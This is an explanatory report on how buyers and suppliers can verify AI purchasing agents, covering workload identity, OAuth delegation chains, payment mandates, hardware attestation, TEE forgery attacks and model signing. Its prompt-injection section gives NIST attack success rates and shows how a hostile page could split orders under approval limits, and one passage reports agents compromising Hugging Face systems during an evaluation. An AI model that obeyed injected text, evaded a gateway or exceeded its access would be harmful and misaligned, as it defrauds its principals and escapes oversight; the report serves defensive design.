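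SPIRE compares only the properties in the registration entry, and these mostly describe where and how the program started. Vega's stated goal that every workload is "continuously verified for integrity" therefore goes beyond what SPIRE checks. A firm could in principle also make the credential depend on a digest of the standing prompt, since Kasselman and colleagues allow issuers to consider an agent's configuration before issuing a credential, and SPIRE accepts custom plugins. This would catch an edited prompt, but it could not cover web pages and emails that the agent has yet to read.

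It is also unclear how many agents one name covers. Otsuka and colleagues describe workload identity as identifying one specific execution, even when thousands of copies run at once. Salowey and colleagues are more cautious, saying that a name may stand for a single copy, a program with many copies or a whole service, and that the issuing organisation decides which. Vega's "billing/payments" would cover every copy that meets the four conditions. If the firm runs 40 purchasing agents under one such name, the name in the log does not show which agent ordered the chairs.

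The reverse problem occurs on platforms where one process serves many agents. SPIRE identifies a caller by its process, so it cannot distinguish two agents inside the same one. In Carleton's solution, the platform signs a statement containing a permanent identifier for each agent, and the receiving service accepts it because its administrator has already approved the platform. That would let the service record which agent did what, provided that the platform keeps its agents apart and labels them correctly, which the service cannot check for itself.

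### A weaker kind of attestation

SPIRE's documentation calls the checks on the machine and the process "attestation". SPIRE collects facts from sources the administrator has chosen to trust, such as the cloud provider and the operating system, and compares those facts with the registration entry. Salowey and colleagues acknowledge that WIMSE defines attestation "quite broadly".

Remote attestation provides stronger evidence because its hardware report can reveal a modified operating system. SPIRE normally relies on information from the operating system, so an intruder who controls that system can falsify it. Using a security chip to identify the machine in SPIRE's first step does not necessarily prevent this, because a machine with the right key may still be running altered software. When a vendor advertises "attested agents", a buyer should ask whether the hardware or the operating system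 measured the software.

### Who can use the evidence about the chairs

Suppose the firm uses SPIRE and finds that its purchasing agent sent the order at 10:05, under a certificate valid from 9:40 to 10:40. Key theft is then less likely, because a thief would have had to copy and use the key within 25 minutes or be active on the machine itself. The certificate does not help the firm choose between the other explanations, such as a misread quantity or a changed instruction.

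The supplier may never see this certificate. Salowey and colleagues describe gateways that replace a program's detailed name with a general one when a request leaves the company, so that outsiders do not learn how its systems are organised. Even if the supplier did see the certificate, it would be the firm's statement about its own program, because the firm runs the SPIRE server and writes the entries. This is fine for an internal investigation, but in a dispute over €18,000 the supplier would be relying on records that the other side controls.

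If the agent signed the order with its one-hour key, the supplier also needs independent evidence that the signature existed before 10:40, because anyone who obtained the key the following week could sign a different order and date it 10:05.

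## Does a valid credential show that someone authorised this action?

Workload identity may show which program sent the order for 100 chairs, but the supplier cares more about whether the firm agreed to it. Delegation credentials come closest to showing this. A valid one is evidence that someone gave the agent certain powers and that the order falls within them. It is much weaker evidence that the firm wanted this particular order, and the broader the powers, the weaker that evidence is.

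### How OAuth delegates access

OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for letting one program use someone's account at another. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, compare delegating to an agent with letting a calendar application read your calendar. Suppose the chair supplier lets customers' agents order through an online service. In the sequence that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, a manager at the firm has to take part once:

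1. The agent sends the manager's browser to the authorisation server, the program that issues tokens for the ordering service, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The manager logs in there and approves the list. This is the consent step, and the agent never sees the manager's password.
3. The server returns a short code through the browser. The agent authenticates itself and trades the code for an access token.
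4. The agent attaches the token to each order. The ordering service checks that the token is valid and that its scope, the list of permissions, covers the request.

A scope is usually a short label such as "place-orders", which says nothing about chairs or euros. Labels can also grant more than anyone meant to. If a token covers several services, its rights are every combination of the two lists:

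rights = scopes × services

If an agent asks to read prices and place orders at both a chair supplier and a computer supplier, it gets four rights. One of them is the right to order computers, even if the agent only needed to look up computer prices.

The manager might approve "place-orders" on Monday and then on Thursday tell the agent to buy 10 chairs, but the token records only Monday's decision. Older software had less of this problem because a click on a button is a fairly clear instruction. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* gives the example of a user who forwards a long email thread with a request attached, leaving the agent to work out what it may do. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the task into a list of permissions before the agent asks for access. This is the step in which €2,000 became €20,000, but their draft leaves out how it should work.

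### Whose name is on the token

Many agents use their user's access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) calls this impersonation, meaning that the agent is indistinguishable from the user within the rights that the token covers. When an agent orders from a supplier for a manager, the token's subject field, "sub", contains the manager's name. Under delegation, the token also has an actor field, "act", containing the agent's name, so the supplier can see that the agent placed the order on the manager's behalf.

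The second name lets the supplier set a lower limit for agents than for people, or block a faulty agent without locking out the manager. Kasselman and colleagues get a similar result by putting the agent's name in the field for the software that requested the token. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) went further by proposing to identify the agent in the consent request itself, but the draft expired in February 2026.

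None of this applies if the agent works through a browser in which the manager is already logged in, because the supplier then receives the manager's ordinary session and no delegation token. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, warns that an agent with a properly limited token may also be able to reach the same account by another route. A valid token then doesn't prove that its limits governed what the agent did. A firm that restricts an agent's token to €2,000 should therefore also prevent the agent from using the manager's password or an open session.

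South and colleagues propose a fuller credential that would let a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action. The credential would identify the agent and the user, list the permissions and the contexts they apply in, and include signatures covering all of this information. They also outline a way to turn permissions written in ordinary language into rules that a computer can enforce and an auditor can read.

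The main benefit is that the other party learns the limits. An instruction in the agent's prompt restricts only the agent, and only as long as the model follows it. South and colleagues describe a user who gives an agent a card number and tells it to stay within a budget. They propose that the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit instead. If the chair supplier's service had held a €2,000 limit for this agent, it would have refused the order for 100 chairs whatever the model had read or misunderstood. But the firm would still have had to enter that limit correctly, and it had entered €20,000 instead.

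### A chain of three agents

Agents also pass work to other agents. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent, A, asks a sourcing agent, B, to find chairs. B belongs to a price-comparison company. B then has an ordering agent, C, place the order, and C belongs to a marketplace that deals with the supplier. A may spend €20,000. It allows B €5,000, and B allows C €2,000. Writing *L* for each agent's limit, the rule is

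*L*(A) ≥ *L*(B) ≥ *L*(C)

C is the least trusted point in the chain, because the firm chose A but has probably never heard of C, and C reads product pages written by strangers. If someone takes control of C, the smaller limit caps the loss on an order at €2,000. If A had passed on its own token, the whole €20,000 would be at risk.

The rule limits the authority of each branch but not their combined authority. A could authorise B to spend €20,000 and authorise another sourcing agent to spend €20,000 as well. Neither would have more authority than A, but together they could spend €40,000. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total, which is hard when the agents belong to different companies.

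When the order reaches the supplier, the token may name the manager as subject and C as current actor, with B and A nested inside as earlier actors. Jones tells recipients to base access decisions on the subject, the current actor and the token's main fields, and describes the earlier actors as "informational only". The supplier sees who was involved and C's final limit, but not A's or B's limits. If B had been allowed €5,000 and had somehow obtained €20,000 for C, the token would look just as valid.

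Inside one company this matters less, because one authorisation server can check every step. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main OAuth method for authorisation across companies. An agent sends its token to its own company's authorisation server and receives a signed grant addressed to the other company's server. It presents the grant there and gets an access token for the other company's service. The first server must verify that the new permissions do not exceed those of the original token. The second company relies on that check and must already trust the first server's keys.

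The first server may also rename the user and remove details before it signs the grant. Schwenkschuster and colleagues describe a bank that passes a customer's transaction limit to a payment company but leaves out the type of account. The chair-buying firm would have a commercial reason to remove details too, because a supplier that learns the firm could pay €20,000 may be less willing to offer a discount.

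In principle, the supplier could check the narrowing itself if every party signed its own step:

*D*₁ = Sign(firm's key; A's public key, €20,000)

*D*₂ = Sign(A's key; B's public key, €5,000, *H*(*D*₁))

*D*₃ = Sign(B's key; C's public key, €2,000, *H*(*D*₂))

The supplier would verify all three signatures and accept an order only up to the smallest limit in the chain, so an agent would gain nothing by granting a higher limit than its own. The drawback is that the supplier learns every limit and every intermediary. The supplier also needs a reliable way to connect the first key with the firm, a step that Reece says no mechanism can remove entirely.

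Revoking access along a chain is also awkward. Jones notes that exchanging one token for another is a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the two. If the firm revokes A's token, C's token may still work until it expires, unless the companies have arranged to notify each other of revocations.

### How far the standards have got

Token exchange has been a published internet standard since 2020. The method for crossing company boundaries is close to becoming one. In *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, DeCock (2026) reported in August that the Internet Engineering Task Force's steering group had approved the draft, which then joined the queue for final editing.

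Checking a whole chain is much less settled. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for it in April. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two kinds of record. In one, the authorisation server attests to the list of agents. In the other, each agent also signs its own step, which gives an auditor better evidence that it took part. Either kind can show the recipient the full list, part of it or only the latest agent. No working group has adopted the proposal. It deals mainly with who took part, and doesn't cover whether the request is safe or the business rules for accepting it.

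Reece's draft, also an individual one, lists requirements without choosing a design. One requirement is that a company must be able to verify from the credential alone, without contacting the company where the chain began, that no step widened the authority. Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism combines this with a fixed principal, revocation across companies and records that can be matched afterwards.

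At a June meeting of the OAuth working group, George Fletcher reported 32 agent-related drafts from the previous six months, seven of them on delegation, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). He had used Claude to sort them. Another participant, Bjorn Hjelm, complained that he saw many solutions but no agreement on the problem. Pieter Kasselman expected some of the longer-term work, which involves replacing infrastructure, to take nearly a decade. A firm that needs to delegate across companies next year will probably have to use the simpler method and a contract.

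### Signed purchase mandates

Payment companies have tried to record the buyer's wishes more accurately by having the buyer sign a description of the purchase. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. In its original design, the merchant signs a cart mandate listing the exact items and price, and a buyer who is present then signs it with a key on their own device. A buyer who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as the kind of product and a maximum price. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

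The card networks announced their own schemes the same year. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token to use in place of the card number. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their web requests, much as Web Bot Auth does, so merchants can recognise agents that Visa has approved. In their 2025 form, these schemes mostly helped a merchant recognise a legitimate agent and accept its payment, while AP2's mandates recorded more about what the buyer had agreed to.

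A cart mandate for 100 chairs would be good evidence for the supplier, since someone at the firm would have had to approve that exact order. How much an intent mandate shows depends on its conditions. If it specified "office chairs, at most €2,000", the supplier could see that the order was a mistake. If it specified "office furniture, at most €20,000", the order would be allowed, and the supplier still couldn't tell whether anyone at the firm wanted 100 chairs. If the agent drafts the mandate and the manager signs without reading it, the signed mandate will include anything the agent misunderstood.

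### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its legitimate authority for the wrong party. Suppose a purchasing agent in a team's chat channel holds the manager's token. An intern with no budget asks it for a new desk, and the agent orders one. The agent is allowed to place orders and the manager is allowed to buy desks, so the supplier sees nothing wrong.

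Reece proposes allowing an action only if the agent may do that kind of thing and the person it is acting for is entitled to the particular resource. In the chat channel, this check works only if the agent passes on the intern's name and not the manager's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* reports that no popular protocol supports agents shared by a group whose members have different permissions.

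The order for 100 chairs would pass even this double check, because the agent may place orders and the manager it acts for may spend €20,000. If the agent ordered the extra 90 chairs because of text on a web page, the deputy was confused about what its own principal wanted, and neither check would detect that.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In January 2025, NIST's AI safety institute published tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a few months old. The agent did simulated tasks, such as handling email, and some of the material it read contained hostile instructions. The strongest attack already in the test set succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest one that specialists developed against this model succeeded 81%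 of the time. When the testers repeated attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

That model is now two years old, so these figures are a poor guide to how often current agents fail. The difference between 11% and 81% matters more, because a vendor that tests only known attacks can honestly report a low number and still have a vulnerable product. Repetition matters even for a much better model. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

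1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. An attacker who can put text on a page that purchasing agents visit every day may get 100 attempts with little effort.

A successful prompt injection leaves the agent's credentials valid. Reece excludes defence against such misuse from the draft, reasoning that limits on delegated authority do not stop an agent from misusing authority it legitimately holds. In February, Booth and colleagues still listed prompt injection as an open question, asking how to prevent it and how to limit the damage afterwards.

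### How much better controls would help

The firm arguably used these tools badly. It could have set a narrower scope, required approval for each order or signed a mandate for the exact purchase. OAuth already supports narrower scopes through Rich Authorization Requests, in which an agent asks for permission to carry out a described operation, such as an order for 10 chairs at no more than €2,000. The table compares a €2,000 limit that the supplier enforces with a manager's approval of each exact order, which could take the form of a cart mandate.

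| Why the order might be for 100 chairs | With a €2,000 limit | With approval of each order |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the quantity | The supplier refuses | The manager can refuse, if they notice the extra zero |
| A web page misled the agent | The supplier refuses this order, but would accept 10 overpriced chairs | The manager can refuse, if something looks wrong |
| A thief copied the agent's key | The thief can still place smaller orders | The thief also needs the manager's approval |
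| A manager changed the instruction | No help if the same manager can raise the limit | The supplier has evidence that the manager agreed |
| The firm wanted 100 chairs and regrets it | The firm would have had to raise the limit first | The supplier has evidence that the firm agreed |

The reply is largely right about this order. A €2,000 limit would have stopped it in the first three cases, even if nobody detected the injection or the theft. The limit does much less to prevent bad purchases under €2,000. It also has to come from somewhere safer than the model's reading of the task, because if the agent sets its own limit after reading the hostile web page, the page can influence the limit too.

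Approval for each order can deal with smaller mistakes, but Kasselman and colleagues insist that a click in the agent's own window is not enough. They say the authorisation server must issue a grant for the approved action. In an early draft that DeCock describes, the supplier's service starts the process by refusing the order and returning a signed description of what needs approval. The agent's software passes this to the authorisation server, which asks the right person and then issues a token for that operation alone. The agent cannot show the manager an order for 10 chairs and send the supplier one for 100, because changing the description would invalidate the supplier's signature.

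Reece adds conditions that are easy to get wrong. An approval should work only once, but a refused attempt should not use it up, or an attacker could waste the manager's approvals by submitting orders that almost match. The approval requirement should also apply at every step of a chain, so that B cannot drop it when passing the work to C. Neither of the two outside implementations Reece reports on yet carries the requirement fully through the chain. Even a perfect record proves only which description the approval was tied to, not that the manager read or understood it.

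This last weakness gets worse as the number of requests grows. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* predicts that users will face thousands of requests and start approving them by reflex. If the firm runs 40 purchasing agents that each place ten orders a day, a manager who gives each request 30 seconds will spend more than three hours a day on approvals. The manager will probably speed up, and after 300 approvals could easily miss that an order is for 100 chairs instead of 10.

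The firm could instead require approval only for orders above €2,000. The manager would then see only a few requests a day and be much more likely to catch the order for 100 chairs. But at €180 a chair, a misled agent could place nine orders for 11 chairs at €1,980 each and buy 99 chairs without needing approval. The firm therefore also needs a threshold for total spending each day, and the supplier or the authorisation server should track that total, not the agent.

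## Can remote attestation show what software and model are running?

Unlike SPIRE's checks, remote attestation starts in the hardware, so it can give the chair supplier good evidence of which program a server started, even if the supplier doesn't trust the server's administrator. But the supplier will rarely learn which model ordered the 100 chairs, since that model usually runs on another company's machines.

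### From measurement to decision

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines roles that later designs have adopted. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party decides what to do. The verifier relies on two other parties. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider, often the software's publisher, supplies the digests that approved software should have.

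Suppose the supplier requires attestation for orders placed by machines. The firm's server is then the attester:

1. When the server starts, code in read-only memory computes a digest of the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system.
2. The bootloader computes a digest of the operating system's core before starting it. The operating system can do the same for the purchasing agent's program. Each layer measures the next, so no layer has to report on itself.
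3. The server signs these measurements with keys that the software it is measuring cannot use.
4. The verifier checks the signatures, compares the digests with the reference values and issues a result.
5. The supplier applies its own rules to the result and accepts or refuses the order.

The verifier can also send a random number for the server to include, which shows that the report is not an old one.

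The firm's server can collect the result from a verifier and attach it to the order, as a traveller carries a passport. Or the supplier can send the evidence to a verifier it chooses. A supplier that expects disputes should prefer the second option, because whoever runs the verifier decides which software counts as good.

### Trusted execution environments

Measuring a program when it starts is of little use if an administrator can change it in memory afterward. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's owner. Intel's older SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that a TEE can hide a computation from the cloud provider and produce a signed attestation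 that it ran the code the customer wanted.

In simplified form, the report is

*R* = Sign(chip's key; *M*, *D*)

*M* is a digest that the chip computes of the software present at the start. *D* is a short piece of data that the software inside the TEE supplies, such as a digest of its settings. The chip signs whatever *D* it receives, so *D* is only as reliable as the software that *M* covers.

A large model mostly runs on separate AI chips, so protecting the main processor alone leaves the model exposed. Nvidia's H100 and some later chips have a protected mode and produce their own reports. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several such parts a composite device. Its verifier has to appraise every part and confirm that the reports come from the same machine.

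### A TRACE record, field by field

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for signed records of how an agent ran. OPAQUE, which sells software for TEEs, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would take over governance of TRACE.

*TRACE* (2026), from AgenTrust, the project behind the format, includes a sample record for a payments agent. AgenTrust also offers a gateway, cMCP, that can produce these records. An agent sends its tool calls to the gateway using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway checks each call against written rules before forwarding it. The table shows where each field's contents would come from if the chair-buying firm used this gateway.

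| Field | In the sample record | Who or what stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Workload name | A SPIFFE name for a payments agent | The firm's identity system vouched for it |
| Model | "claude-sonnet-4-6" and a digest of its weights | Software asserted it |
| Hardware measurement | A digest from an AMD SEV-SNP machine | Hardware measured it |
| Policy | A digest of the rules, and the mode "enforce" | The gateway measured the rules; hardware signed the result |
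| Data label | "confidential" | A person or program asserted it |
| Tool transcript | A digest, and a count of three calls | The gateway recorded it |
| Appraisal | "affirming" | An outside verifier vouched for it |

The hardware measurement is the strongest field, but here it describes the gateway's machine. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) explains that the gateway runs in a TEE so that the agent cannot tamper with it. The agent, with its prompt and memory, can run on an ordinary server outside the TEE. The record may therefore list the purchasing agent's name next to the measurement of a different program.

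The workload name is only as reliable as the firm's own registration of its programs. The sample includes the name but not the certificate that would let an outsider check it.

The policy digest is more useful. If the firm shows the supplier its rules, the supplier can compute their digest and compare it with the one in the record. This check has a weakness, because the gateway measures its own code along with the rules, and on AMD and Intel machines it passes the result to the chip as *D*. Birkholz and colleagues would normally have an earlier layer take the measurement. An altered gateway could pass on the approved digest while applying other rules, so the verifier must check that *M* also covers the gateway. Whether it does depends on how the firm built the virtual machine. The project's June page, *cMCP* (2026), claims that "no code runs before this measurement", which cannot be literally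 true if the gateway takes the measurement. In its newer description, AgenTrust says only that the gateway takes it before handling any calls.

The data label is a judgement by a person or program, which no processor can measure.

The tool transcript comes from the gateway's log. For each call, it gives the tool's name, the class of data and whether the rules allowed the call. The transcript would show a supplier that the agent had called an ordering tool once and that the gateway had allowed the call, but not whether the order was for 10 chairs or 100.

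A recipient can verify little more about the data label than that nobody has changed it since signing, although AgenTrust describes every field as "independently verifiable". In the sample, the time of issue corresponds to 23 June 2025, but the entry in a public registry is dated 23 June 2026. This is surely a slip in a hand-made illustration, but a real signature would still have verified with the wrong year in place.

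Relying on the appraisal field means trusting whoever runs the verifier. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) proposes that producing evidence should be free and open, but that vouching for it at scale should be a business, as it is with certificates. Siddique, who works for OPAQUE, concedes that a commercial authority would bring back some of the concentration of power that an open format is meant to avoid.

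### Who can measure a model behind an API?

The sample gives a digest for the weights (the numbers that training produced) of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic does not give its customers these weights. A gateway that reaches Claude through Anthropic's API has no file to measure, so it can only copy a digest that someone else supplies. AgenTrust's newer summary of the gateway's most-used fields lists no model digest.

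Only a company that runs the model's servers could take the measurement, in this case Anthropic or a cloud company that hosts Claude for it. To convince the chair supplier, that company would have to load the weights in a protected environment that covers both the main processor and the AI chips, and have measured software compute their digest. The developer would have to publish the digest that the weights should have, or one for each numerical format if the provider serves the model in several.

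The provider would also have to link each answer to the machine it had attested. Otherwise, it could attest one server and answer from another that ran a cheaper model. An individual internet draft by Sharif lists this silent substitution as a threat. It proposes tying a signing key to a particular deployed model and signing every output. If the firm's agent kept a signed answer specifying 100 chairs, the firm could then show that the answer came from the model it had chosen.

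This would settle only a dispute over whether the provider had swapped the model. The supplier would still not know how well the model handles quantities. Providers also have little reason to accept the extra cost and lost flexibility unless large customers demand it.

Open-weight models are easier to attest because the deployer has the file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) quotes OPAQUE's warning that having the weights does not prove that an approved model ran unmodified. OPAQUE is right, but a deployer can provide further evidence by using a small, measured program in a TEE to compute the digest of the weights as it loads them. An outsider can compare that digest with the published one. The comparison does not show where the file came from or how the developer made it.

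A developer can also combine attestation with encryption. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that puts an encrypted model on its customers' devices and releases the key only to a device that passes attestation. The manufacturer does this to keep the model secret, but it also gains some control over which software can run the model.

### Does such a record prove what an agent did?

Infosecurity Magazine also quotes Aaron Fulkerson, OPAQUE's chief executive, who expects that general adoption of TRACE will let people prove what AI agents "actually did". Fulkerson's colleague Siddique makes a narrower claim, that a record covers the gateway: which tools the agent called, the policy decision on each call and which policy the gateway had loaded. Siddique says the record does not yet cover the tool's side of the exchange or show that the policy is the right one. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux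 Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, adds that the evidence does not prove that a model's decisions are correct, safe or lawful.

Siddique's version is more credible, because a gateway cannot record a call that bypasses it, such as an order the agent places through a manager's open browser session. AgenTrust offers an experimental sandbox to confine agents, which suggests the project takes this problem seriously.

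OPAQUE argued for TRACE by citing an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. It fairly pointed out that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. An attested record could help investigators establish which rules a gateway had loaded, but an agent that breaks out of its sandbox is unlikely to keep sending its calls through the gateway.

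The gateway offers real protection against a dishonest administrator. AgenTrust lists three things such a person can do to ordinary software: replace the rules after someone has approved them, reverse a decision in memory, and rebuild the log with the signing key. A TEE makes all three much harder. If the firm's rules limited each order to €2,000, a record containing the digest of those rules and showing that the gateway was set to block forbidden calls would be good evidence that the €18,000 order did not pass through that gateway. The firm could use this to argue that a thief had placed the order elsewhere.

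AgenTrust's gateway blocks forbidden calls by default. In advisory mode it logs them but forwards them anyway, and in silent mode it forwards them without logging the violation. The quick-start example uses advisory mode, which a company could leave on by accident. The gateway can also run without special hardware, in which case its records have signatures but no hardware report. A supplier that checks only the signature and the policy digest would miss both problems.

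The tools are also at an early stage. AgenTrust calls the gateway a developer preview. Siddique reported in July that the project had tested its verifiers against genuine reports from AMD and Intel machines. The project had yet to run tests with security chips, a cheaper option that AgenTrust rates as medium assurance, or to add support for protected AI chips.

### How long a report stays true

A hardware report describes a machine at one moment, but people rely on it for some time afterward. By default, AgenTrust's gateway treats its attestation as fresh for 24 hours. The order for 100 chairs could therefore arrive at 10:05 with a record based on a measurement from the previous morning.

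*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as "overwhelmingly static". A program that passes the check at startup may later load unauthorised code or leak data without any change to its report. The draft, which the research organisation MITRE published with two companies, proposes repeated checks of the hardware and firmware, the software image, and the running system.

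The checking program would run inside the protected environment or right beside it and publish only a verdict of pass, alert or fail. Keeping the raw evidence there avoids transferring large amounts of data, since a check of the operating system's core may examine gigabytes of memory, and avoids revealing how the system works. A company could connect the verdict to SPIRE, so that a program receives its next certificate only while it passes.

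Repeated checks have gaps too. If a check takes place every *T* seconds and an intruder changes the system for *d* seconds at a random moment, then restores it, the chance of a check catching the change is

*d* / *T*, for *d* smaller than *T*

If checks run every five minutes, a change that lasts ten seconds, long enough to send an order, has about a 3% chance of being detected unless it leaves traces. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* acknowledges that continuous attestation at runtime "remains largely undefined", so buyers should ask vendors who offer it what they check and how often.

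More frequent checks also don't help against prompt injection. If a hostile web page tricks the agent into ordering 100 chairs, the approved program is still running and every digest of its code is still correct, because the page is input data and doesn't change the code.

### What the approved digest stands for

A matching digest shows that the software is the same as the software the digest was originally taken from, but someone still has to know what that software does. If the firm's supplier sends a 64-character digest and says it identifies the approved gateway, the firm can use it only to check whether the gateway changes later.

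*Attestation in the age of AI*, from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that sets standards for security chips, argues that an opaque digest offers no meaningful protection if a state forces a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build. The provider would publish that build's digest as the reference value.

Open source code helps if others can build it and get exactly the same file. A reviewer can then read the code, build it and vouch for the digest. But every update produces a new digest, so the review has to be repeated each time. A company that updates its gateway weekly will probably approve most new digests without a review. Attestation would then still protect it against unauthorised changes, but not against mistakes in the updates it approved.

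This approach works better for a small gateway than for a model. A skilled reviewer can read a few thousand lines of code and form a reasonable view of what they do, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. A model's digest therefore has to be linked to test results. Running those tests inside protected hardware can strengthen the link, but it doesn't make the tests better at predicting behaviour.

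### Forged reports

Remote attestation assumes that only genuine hardware can sign a report. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that let someone with physical access to a server break this assumption.

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes two attacks. WireTap exposed the key that signs attestations for Intel's SGX, so an attacker could forge them. Battering RAM let an attacker read and change SGX's protected memory, and falsify attestations for AMD's SEV-SNP.

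*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, extended the problem to newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that were fully updated and had full trusted status. With these keys they could sign any SGX or TDX report for software running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for AI chips while running the work outside any protected environment, and used an attestation from one computer as if it belonged to another.

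Chuang and colleagues describe extracting attestation keys only from Intel systems, though Siddique writes that TEE.fail extracted them from AMD systems too. On AMD's latest server processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. That is still a problem for the chair supplier, because the purchasing agent's key might be in such a machine.

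The attacks require physical access to the machine and, for TEE.fail, control of its operating system, as Schneier notes. A stranger on the internet has neither, and staff at a large data centre would take a considerable risk. But a company that runs its own server has both. If the chair-buying firm wanted to deceive its supplier about an €18,000 order, it could probably afford the equipment, which costs under $1,000, but it might lack the skill. An attacker can also spread the cost over many frauds, because one stolen key can sign false reports until the chip maker stops trusting it.

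### The manufacturers' replies and the attacks of 2026

Intel treats physical attacks of this kind as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), as it did earlier ones. For the same reason, AMD plans no mitigation, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD also treats the technique used by Battering RAM as out of scope.

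The manufacturers had already excluded such attacks from what they promised, because they designed these systems for data centres where the operator guards the machines. Chuang and colleagues answer that many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. One example is BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum ecosystem that processes millions of dollars a month, where a malicious operator could use the attack to trade ahead of other users without detection. Both sides are right, and the blame lies mostly with companies that sell TEE-based products as protecting outsiders from the operator without mentioning this exclusion.

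Fixes for existing chips look unlikely. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot update the memory encryption of current processors. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic and proposes that organisations endorse particular machines as their own. Some blockchain projects already check that a processor is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only listed processors. These measures should work fairly well, but they again require trust in the operator, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

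AMD sometimes fixes problems that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for another attack that requires physical access. A verifier can refuse machines with old firmware because hardware reports include the firmware version. This check would not have stopped TEE.fail, because the Intel machines in that work were fully up to date.

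Fabricked, an attack from 2026, is harder for a manufacturer to dismiss because it needed no physical access and came from a malicious cloud host, which SEV-SNP is meant to keep out. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack, presented in a USENIX Security paper, worked every time and let the host read and change the memory of virtual machines that SEV-SNP was protecting and forge their attestation reports.

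For the chair supplier, an attestation from a server at a large, reputable cloud company is therefore worth much more than one from a server in the firm's own office, even if the two reports are identical. The supplier should ask for independent evidence of where the machine is, because a forger can put anything in the report itself.

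## What does a signed record of a model's origin say about the model?

A developer can sign a model file so that anyone who downloads it can detect later changes and check which key or account signed it. The developer can also sign a description of how it made the model, but readers have to trust the developer for most of the details. Neither record shows how the model will behave. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive the file, so they can't check it against the signature.

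### From training data to a running service

Suppose the chair-buying firm rents its purchasing agent from a software company. That company downloaded a model with public weights, trained it further on old purchase orders (fine-tuning), compressed it to run on cheaper chips and put it on a server. Someone could sign a statement at each step.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts signed statements about a model into three types of claim. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. Every claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A", and CoSAI advises recipients to start by deciding whether they trust A. If recipients discover that A lied, they can stop trusting A, but they may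 have been running the model for months by then.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts a system of signed labels, best known for its use on photographs, to reveal tampering with datasets as well as software and models.

| Link in the chain | Possible record | What a recipient can check | What the signer only declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A signed digest of the dataset | Whether a copy of the data matches, if the recipient has one | Where the data came from |
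| Training run | A signed build record | Which platform or company signed it, and for which file | That the run used these inputs and no others |
| Model file | A signature over all the files | Whether any file has changed since signing | Any description added to the signature |
| Components | An AI bill of materials | Whether the listed items match their digests, if the recipient can get them | That the list is complete |
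| Hosted service | Usually only a model name | The replies | Which model wrote them |

### Signing the model file

OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, covers the model file. NVIDIA, Google and the security company HiddenLayer developed it with the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. The publisher's software lists every file in the model with its digest, and then signs the whole list:

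*F* = the name and digest of every file in the model

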